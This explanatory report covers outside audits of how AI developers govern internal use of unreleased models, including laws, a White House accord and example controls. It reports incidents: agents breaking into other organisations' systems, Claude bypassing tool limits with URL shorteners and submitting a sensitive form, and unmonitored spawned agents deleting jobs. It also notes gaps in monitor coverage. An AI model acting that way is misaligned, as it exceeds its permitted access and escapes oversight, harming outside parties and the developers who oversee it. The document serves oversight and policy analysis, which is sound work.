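# Third-party assurance of how AI developers govern their unreleased models

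## What is an audit of internal governance, and why do unreleased models call for one?

An audit of internal governance is an outside examination of a company's rules for running itself and whether its staff follow them. At an AI developer, the rules of most interest cover the use of the company's own models: who may run a new model, who has to agree first, what staff record, and what they do when something goes wrong. For example, a rule might forbid staff to use a new model until a named group has approved it.

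Someone who wants to know whether that company is being careful could test the model. Evaluators give it tasks, try to get it to deceive its users or evade its restrictions, and judge from the results whether staff can safely use it. An auditor of the rule checks whether the group existed, what information its members had when they decided, what date they approved the model, and what date the first employee or automated agent ran it. The auditor needs access logs, minutes and interviews to establish this, and may never run the model.

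Rules of this kind have been both proposed and adopted. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, proposes that a team of technical and governance staff report on each system and that a separate board, possibly of independent experts, make the final decision. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a simpler version for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Previously, staff could use a version of a model as soon as the company judged it ready on the evaluations it ran during training. This time the company kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools (software in which a model carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running code) for 24 hours, and only a small testing group could use it. A team of safety and security researchers ran about a dozen quick assessments, which included replaying a week of real prompts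 from internal coding agents and trying to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model). The company lifted the block only after the team had compiled a single recommendation and research leadership had reviewed it.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning settled aims at odds with the developer's, and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later said that the 24 hours of testing had missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which staff saw only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The company says this was because many of the worst behaviours were rare, the testers had not pressed the model hard enough in long-running tasks, and the short window led them to focus on the most blatant failures.

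If an outside auditor had examined this gate and the records had matched Anthropic's description, the auditor would have concluded that the rule worked. That would have been correct, but readers would have learned nothing from it about the behaviours that surfaced later. An auditor can also find a breach where a model evaluator would find nothing to report, for example if a manager lets staff use a harmless model a day before it is approved. An audit of the rule is still useful because it covers every model that should have gone through the gate in a year, including any that no outsider tested, whereas a test covers only the version the evaluators had. Checking the rule also gives some evidence of whether a bad test result would have stopped anything.

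### The terms and the parties

In auditing, a *control* is a rule, check or technical restriction meant to prevent or detect a specified failure. The required approval is a control, and so is the software that blocks staff access until the approval is given. *Process assurance* is an independent, evidence-based conclusion about whether an organisation's controls exist and work, as distinct from a test of its product. The auditor usually starts from an *assertion*, management's written claim that its controls meet the *criteria*, which are the benchmarks the auditor uses to judge them. Here the assertion might be that between January and June nobody used a new model before the group had approved it. The criteria would have to specify what an approval must contain, who may give it, and what counts as a new model.

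That last item is difficult. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a company's internal systems have no release schedule to keep them stable, so engineers can continuously retrain them and connect them to other systems. If the criteria let the company decide what counts as "new", its managers could truthfully say that the group approved every new model, even if large changes went through as updates to old ones.

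*Internal deployment* means making a model available for use inside the company that built it, by staff or by automated agents. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, in which engineers build a tool that is not yet doing any work, and they limit the term to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this is too narrow. They include any model that the developer uses for work that materially shapes its research, development or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can buy the same model. Auditors have good reason to prefer this broader definition, because under the narrower one a model would drop out of the audit on the day of its release, even though the copies inside the company might keep every permission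 they had before. An *unreleased model*, one that the public cannot use whether or not the company plans a release, is therefore the hardest case of internal deployment but not the only one.

An audit involves three parties. The company makes an assertion and supplies evidence for it. The auditor tests the evidence and issues a report. The third party is the report's users, such as regulators, investors, insurers, customers and the public, who cannot see the evidence and so depend on the auditor's competence and independence. Accountants call the formal version of this arrangement an attestation engagement, and they already use it for computer security.

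In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader audit for the leading AI companies. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information, and would both verify particular claims a company makes about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. Process assurance is one component of such an audit. They include it because, they argue, risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, so an evaluator who examines only one of these could assess it correctly and still reach a false conclusion about the company.

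### Why a release is the wrong trigger

Most outside scrutiny of AI models has come shortly before a release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which evaluators get remote access to a version of the model, send it prompts and study the answers, but don't see the live systems in which the company itself uses it. A company that plans no release has no such occasion to invite outside evaluators. Kwon and Casper trace this focus on releases to the regulation of ordinary products, which assumes that a firm develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale. Some recent laws do cover internal use, but with gaps.

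Release also brings informal scrutiny from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper note that this scrutiny is absent while a model stays inside the company, and outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. Disclosure can also come late. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, the company began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests) six weeks later, on 7 April. It was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model it was not making generally available.

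The internal version of a model may also be more dangerous than the public one. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them. Kwon and Casper report that researchers inside these companies often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that some employees can rewrite a model's standing instructions. Internal agents may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, they may also have access to model weights and safety-testing infrastructure. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model with such access could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the data used to train the company's next model. In that last case, an internal decision that nobody outside the company had been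 able to examine would eventually affect the public. Some of the danger has already materialised. In 2026, internal models at several developers got into other organisations' computer systems during testing.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research and development its models do, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of this work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy on Anthropic's scale, meaning that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude worked with full autonomy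 on none of the tasks. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. This is a weak basis for an exact percentage, since the company's own model is grading the company's use of that model. The size of the increase over six months is harder to attribute to the method alone, provided the method stayed the same.

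From August to October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied a related question at Anthropic using internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that the company's models were probably improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping human researchers. This account is more cautious than "Claude leads 26%" may suggest, but in both, AI used inside the company helps make later models.

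The same Anthropic publication shows why supervision of this work depends on procedure. In August an automated monitor examined more than a billion decisions by the company's agents and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports, or at least 20,000 actions in the month. Other software reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and a person sees about 50 of them. Thresholds, queues and staffing determine whether those are the right 50, and an evaluator who tests the model remotely learns nothing about these factors.

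The gap between internal and public models has grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, who told her that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some of that capability is visible from outside, since an Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis using an unreleased research version of Claude. People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future models of this strength for internal use, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the companies did reserve them, checks that begin only with a planned release would miss the models that worried staff most.

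### Secrecy and oversight

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep outsiders away from unreleased models. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Research methods are very valuable to competitors. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues observe that even a basic description of how a company allocates its computing power could reveal a new training run long before release, or convince rivals that they must speed up their own internal work. Details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them.

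Secrecy can make an assessment harder for readers to check. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That may well be true, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on METR's authority.

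Taking them on the developer's authority would be worse. A developer competes on capability and speed while deciding when its own systems are too risky to use, and Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this can put on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Honest work can also fall short. When METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The risk may have been as low as Anthropic believed, but it took an outside reviewer to say publicly that the survey could not establish this.

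An audit of process is an attempt to satisfy both sides. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries and show the sensitive details only to trusted third parties and regulators. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already open confidential records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. An auditor can check whether an approval came before a model's first use without seeing the weights or the training recipe. The check still exposes some sensitive information, since a competitor could learn from a complete list of approvals how many models the company has and when it built them. But an auditor can keep a list confidential far more easily than a developer can recover stolen weights.

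Audits of internal governance may fall short for two reasons. First, Kwon and Casper argue that when an AI system can call on other systems, change the code they run on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint, including a periodic audit, captures the combined risk. An approval gate is also a checkpoint, so an auditor who looked only at the gate would miss later changes to the model. Second, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to a company's staff.

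## Who has required or promised such audits?

So far, Illinois is the only US state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will voluntarily hire one by 31 December 2026. California and New York have passed similar laws that don't require an audit, and the European Union relies on outside evaluators who test models.

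### The Illinois statute

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's annual audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

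The Act applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement covers only those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms affected. A company comes under the Act whether or not it releases the model, because the definition depends on training. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to capability. If engineers learn to train an equally capable model below the threshold, that model falls outside the Act.

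The Act takes effect in stages, so summaries of it can give different start dates. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and new whistleblower protections apply, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the statute, the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

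The duty to have a published safety framework, which explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models, also begins on 1 January 2028. The first auditors may therefore have very little record of compliance with Illinois law to examine, although they could look at how the developer followed the framework California already requires. The Act sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first reports could come well after the requirement begins.

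The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail in the report, including whether the developer has put senior people with enough power in charge of them. This assessment may prove more informative than the verdict on compliance, because an auditor could find no deviation from the framework and still report that the head of safety has no authority to keep a model out of use.

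The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially" or "material". It told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but in American accounting "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, and it is unclear how those rules apply to an AI safety framework. It is also unclear whether the auditor must reach reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, or may do less work and offer a lower level of assurance. Two auditors could therefore follow the same text and do audits of very different depth.

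The Act is more specific about independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must also be demonstrably competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor. No state body has to approve the choice, and the developer can keep the same auditor indefinitely.

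The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, but the Act gives those officials no right to demand the full version. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, which should at least let readers judge how thorough the audit was.

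The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, but only the attorney general can seek penalties over the audit or the framework. Those penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the leading developers earn far more. A developer is liable if it fails to have the audit done or to comply with its own framework. The attorney general could use a critical audit report as evidence of a violation, but the report is not itself a violation.

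### How the audit reaches unreleased models

Parts of the Illinois Act share the focus on releases that Kwon and Casper criticise. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it keeps internal.

The audit covers internal use indirectly, through the framework that the Act requires a large developer to write and follow. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by its own staff, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model evading oversight mechanisms. Finally, it must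 describe the internal governance that ensures all this gets done. Since the auditor checks compliance with the whole section, including the duty to follow the framework, the auditor should find out if the developer has broken a commitment about internal use.

Suppose Anthropic's framework had included its 24-hour block on the internal use of Mythos Preview, and a manager had let staff use the model after ten hours. The company would have failed to comply with its framework, and the auditor would have had to report this if it was material. If the rule had appeared only in an internal memo, the manager would probably not have breached the Act, though the auditor might still have mentioned the episode when assessing internal controls.

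Illinois mainly requires a *compliance review*, which checks whether a company follows its own framework, rather than an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the framework would be good enough if followed. The Act lists topics on which developers must describe their approach but sets few minimum standards for the approach itself, so much depends on what they choose to write. A company that promises to "consider relevant risks before extensive internal use" can comply more easily, and with less risk of a penalty, than one that promises a named committee, a fixed test and a 24-hour wait. Such a company also has latitude in interpreting "extensively", because the Act does not specify how many employees or automated agents must use a model before that use counts as extensive.

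Some provisions do give the developer reasons to write a good framework. The framework is public, so outsiders can see if it is vague, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it carries out the framework. But the auditor has no clear duty to say if the framework is poor.

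The same section of the Act requires large developers to send the emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. An auditor should check whether the company sent these summaries. The public will not see them, because the Act exempts them from the state's freedom of information law and limits access to officials who need to know.

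The audit does not cover the separate section on reporting serious incidents. Under that section, a developer must report, for example, a model that deceives it to undermine its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That could easily happen during internal use, and the developer would have 72 hours to tell the state. The auditor must examine whether the company followed its framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but need not check whether it met the 72-hour deadline. A careful auditor would probably check both, since the records are likely to be the same.

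Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy and operate their models in those states. This is convincing for public models, but less so for a model that a company never sells and runs only on its own computers in some other state. The Act's framework and audit provisions contain no exception for such a model, but a developer might challenge Illinois's power to regulate it.

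### Laws and codes without a governance audit

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that the three state laws are very similar in scope and substance, and that the audit requirement is the prominent exception. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier draft would also have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure.

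These laws give officials some information about internal use, and developers face penalties for false statements. But the state can't act on a false statement until someone discovers that it is false. Without an auditor, that person would most likely be an employee who comes forward or an investigator looking into an incident.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to the company's own tests. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The Code also asks companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk processes are adequate,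 with outside assurance "as appropriate". A signatory could therefore have evaluators test every model it sells in Europe without letting an outsider check who approved the model's internal use.

Other proposals, including California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Virginia's HB 797, concern the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection from lawsuits. The original version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol on a public register and created a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register identifies the auditors a developer may hire and gives the state some control over bad ones, but it does not by itself require anyone to commission an audit or make the auditors independent. In July 2026, law firms described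 Illinois as the first state to make such audits compulsory.

Bills in Congress have taken two approaches. The VET AI Act, which Senator John Hickenlooper first introduced in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assurance of AI systems. These could eventually supply some of the criteria that Illinois left out. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which again means examining the model. Neither is likely to become law soon. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September 2026 that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that President Trump still opposed federal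 legislation.

### The White House accord

Trump instead supported a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The government was under pressure to respond to recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

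Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to implement "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent external auditor who would assess whether the controls were working. Each company would also set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. On this description, the external auditor would provide process assurance, much as in Illinois.

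One of the hacking incidents shows why such an audit might be useful. Duball cites a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the company's AI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives had also pressed for faster testing. An auditor with access to the emails and approval records might have noticed these problems.

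The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but argues that it leaves other questions about governing these systems unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected to self-regulation itself, telling reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

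The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

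The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and until the standards exist, the auditors have no agreed criteria for judging the controls. An auditor hired in December could spend January helping to write the standards, but auditing against criteria it helped write would make it less independent. The board committees may also have no audit report to read when they meet because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline.

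The scope of the audits is also uncertain. In September, according to Rugaber and colleagues, auditors were to check whether the companies' controls were working. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) said they would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. By December, the White House was saying that companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

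Judging whether a model behaves as intended is a different job from reviewing a company's internal approvals, because the auditor needs people who can test models. "Monitoring" also suggests continuous work, while an audit usually looks back over a period. The companies may have used the words loosely. But if they meant the December wording literally, a company could keep its promise by hiring a firm to test its models, without ever showing anyone its internal approvals.

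The controls may turn out to be narrow. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post, their purpose is to check models' alignment where it matters most, so that no model gets into computer systems in ways the company did not expect. That is a sensible response to the hacking incidents, but a company could write standards that cover only this and omit matters such as who may use an unreleased model or what happens when staff disagree about whether it is ready.

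The December commitments do not specify how much confidence the auditor's conclusion should provide, what would make an auditor independent, whether anyone outside the company will see the report, or whether the audit covers models that the company never releases. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a "giant loophole" in the commitments, and the article's subheading raises the question of who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it stands to gain if the companies have to use accredited auditors, but the commitments do leave open who audits the auditors.

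A federal scheme could replace the Illinois audit. The Act allows a developer to comply by instead meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as suitable. The federal rules must require independent audits and set standards for incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The accord would probably not qualify in its current form, because it requires nothing and the announced commitments do not include incident reporting. If the government later turned it into binding rules with those elements, one audit might satisfy both the federal rules and the Act.

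The main instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | What outsiders examine | Criteria | Who examines | What is published | From when | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the framework section of the Act, and internal controls | The Act and the developer's own framework | A third party that the developer chooses and pays | Summary and redacted report | 1 January 2028 at the earliest | Yes |
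| California SB 53 | No audit required | None for an audit | Nobody | The developer's framework and transparency reports | January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None for an audit | Nobody | The developer's own disclosures | January 2027 | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | The model | Severe risks covered by the Code | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries where needed to limit risk | August 2025 | Voluntary to sign, but linked to a binding law |
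| White House accord | Internal controls (September wording) or "model safety" (December wording) | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 | An external auditor that each company hires | No commitment in the December terms | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No |

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site. They could watch staff make a decision about an unreleased model, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct it from records months later. But this access is voluntary, and the company could withdraw it, perhaps just when the evaluators had found something embarrassing. From 2028, a company that withdrew access from its Illinois auditor in this way would be breaking the law.

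## Which internal rules and decisions would an auditor examine?

An auditor who arrives months after a decision can examine it only if someone wrote it down. The hypothetical example in this section shows what a company should write down. A developer trains a model in January, uses it internally until June and never releases it. Most of what goes wrong with this model has gone wrong at a real company.

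### One model from training to withdrawal

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, most of which nobody ever uses. Once a researcher connects one to a coding tool, the company has a model in use, and somebody has to decide that the company's rules now apply. The head of training could do this, but it would be safer if the company's software blocked any checkpoint without an entry in a central register. The entry should give an identifier, the date, the earlier model the checkpoint came from and the person responsible. Auditors pick the approvals they will check from this register, so they will probably never ask about a model that isn't in it.

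The next decision is whether a small group may use the model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions. The company also reviews models before internal deployment, a process covered in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that report, *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* (2026), this review is kept short out of practical necessity. It consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and most or all of the test results come from older checkpoints. Anthropic plans to use "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, only internally, and staff began using it in places with better controls. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps happen before internal deployment, since internal use may be the biggest danger.

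A discussion leaves an auditor little to examine, so the officer should sign a dated memo that identifies which checkpoint produced each test result, lists the first users and notes any objections.

In March the developer wants to go from 30 users to 2,000. This needs a separate decision, because the early users have produced evidence that the original approvers didn't have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model trained for long-running tasks after seeing new kinds of failure during limited internal use, which its existing evaluations had missed. Someone other than the manager who wants the model should decide on the expansion, and should record what the early users found and what engineers fixed. Each grant of access should have an end date, since people change jobs and contractors leave. Access to the weights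 themselves should have stricter rules. Anthropic's log of changes to its policy (2026) includes non-binding plans from October 2024 to grant only temporary access to weights, with a stated justification and an employee's approval.

Soon staff want the model to work by itself, as an agent. Somebody must then decide which systems each agent may read or change, and whether it may start other agents. The security team should set these limits, and the employee who launches an agent should answer for it. Mowshowitz recounts a failure at Anthropic, where an employee whose AI use the company didn't monitor gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and because of old instructions these ran unmonitored and with permission checks switched off. Staff found out only after an agent had deleted other jobs running there, apparently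 by accident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, notes that Anthropic had no monitoring record to confirm its account. An auditor could report that the controls had failed, but would struggle to establish what the agents had done.

Suppose engineers retrain the model in April and connect it to the internet. The company should have decided beforehand whether this counts as a new model. For example, it could require fresh approval whenever a model loses a safeguard or gets a tool that reaches outside the company. Small changes can add up without triggering such a rule, so each approval should also expire after a few months. The auditor would examine the change request, which should cite the approval it relies on.

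In the invented case, an incident occurs in May. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some real incidents. Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but because some cases involved government websites, it briefed the White House and notified each agency. In the invented case, a safety officer on call should decide how serious the incident is, who must be told and whether the model keeps running. The officer should record when the incident began, when someone noticed it and when each notice went out. A long delay in noticing the incident suggests poor monitoring, and a long delay in telling anyone outside the team suggests poor management.

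A named person at the developer needs the power to withdraw a model from use at once, without asking the research manager whose project will suffer. The withdrawal order should list everywhere the model runs, state what will happen to the weights and name who could approve a return to use. Scheduled jobs and other agents may keep calling the model after people have stopped using it, so an auditor should search the logs for any use after the order.

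### The controls and how to test them

These decisions rely on eight kinds of control: the model register, access grants and removals, approval before internal deployment, limits on agents' permissions, monitoring and escalation, exceptions and emergency overrides, incident handling, and board oversight. The table gives examples. "Published" means that Anthropic has described the control in a policy, plan or report, and "illustrative" means an example of what a company could adopt. All the tests are illustrative, as are the owners in all but the last three rows.

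| Failure feared | Control | Owner | Evidence | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use a model that nobody has listed | Register of every version that people or agents can run | Head of infrastructure | Register, usage logs | Look in the logs for versions missing from the register | Illustrative |
| An insider copies the weights | Temporary access, with a justification and approval | Head of security | Requests, access logs | Check that approval came first and access ended on time | Published: Anthropic's non-binding 2024 plans |
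| Staff use a dangerous model before anyone has reviewed it | Review before internal deployment | Senior safety officer | Signed memo, access log | Compare the approval time with the first use | Published: Anthropic's August report |
| An agent has more power than its task needs | Approved permissions, which also bind any agents it starts | Security team | Settings and their history | Compare live permissions with approved ones | Illustrative |
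| Nobody sees an agent's harmful action | Automated monitoring, with human review of the worst cases | Monitoring team | Traffic totals, flags, review notes | Plant harmless test cases and follow them through | Published: Anthropic's August report |
| A temporary exemption becomes permanent | Approver, reason and expiry date for every exemption | Head of risk | Exemption log, live settings | Find every disabled safeguard and look for its exemption | Illustrative |
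| A withdrawn model keeps running | Order that ends all access | Officer with power to stop use | Order, usage logs | Look for use after the order | Illustrative |
| Managers bury a report that staff broke the rules | Prompt investigation and quarterly updates to the board | Responsible Scaling Officer and another executive | Reports, case files, board papers | Follow each report from receipt to the board | Published: Anthropic's policy |
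| A much riskier internal model gets no public analysis | Analysis within 30 days of determining that it is riskier | Anthropic | Dated determination, publication date | Count the days, and look for models without a determination | Published: Anthropic's policy |
| Directors don't learn how risky the models are | Risk Report goes to the board after approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approved report, board papers | Check that the board received the version they approved | Published: Anthropic's policy |

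An auditor should examine exemptions closely, because even a safeguard that works perfectly gives no protection where it is switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report: 11 months without bio classifiers*, reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz explains that the traffic carried an "internal use" flag and that about 50,000 people were involved. An auditor who started from a log of exemptions would have missed this one if nobody had logged it, so the auditor should start from the live settings and ask who approved switching off each safeguard. Staff may also need to break a rule in an emergency, for instance to stop an attack. The company can allow this if a second person has to review the override within, say, a day.

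An auditor can't easily assess monitoring without knowing what share of activity it covers. In the setup Mowshowitz quotes, one monitor covered all the extended-reasoning output that most internal users got from the most common agent tools, but the company sampled only 0.2% of some other traffic in which a model used tools. Managers could truthfully say that they monitor their agents while nearly all activity of some kinds goes unexamined. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later extended monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use and was building controls to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An auditor would want the company to give a percentage instead of "most".

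Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend checking whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harm, and whether staff escalate and review the flags. An auditor can use logs to check coverage and escalation, but someone has to test a monitor to find out whether it recognises harmful behaviour.

Records of board oversight can also mislead, because board papers show that directors received a report but not whether they discussed it before approving it. Better evidence would be a decision that management changed after a director questioned it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so in August. That may have been reasonable, but an auditor could ask whether the trustees discussed requesting one.

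### What Apollo Research proposed

Several of these controls resemble proposals in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper from the safety lab Apollo Research. The paper recommends that developers extend their safety frameworks to internal use, so that they test a model for dangerous capabilities and for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before staff rely on it. It also proposes internal usage policies that specify which people and which other AI systems can use a model, and for what purposes. Under its proposals, developers would also share important facts about internal deployment with selected outsiders, such as governments, and plan with governments for emergencies.

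The usage policy would be the easiest of these to audit, since an auditor could compare a list of permitted users and purposes with the logs. The tests for scheming would be harder because an auditor checking process could confirm only that staff had run them, as with Anthropic's 24-hour gate.

Under Apollo's plan for approvals, one team reports on a system and a separate board decides. This would help an auditor because the team would have to put its evidence in writing for people who had not gathered it, and the auditor could check whether anyone sat on both bodies. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on a Risk Report. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that the company adds little to risks that other developers already create.

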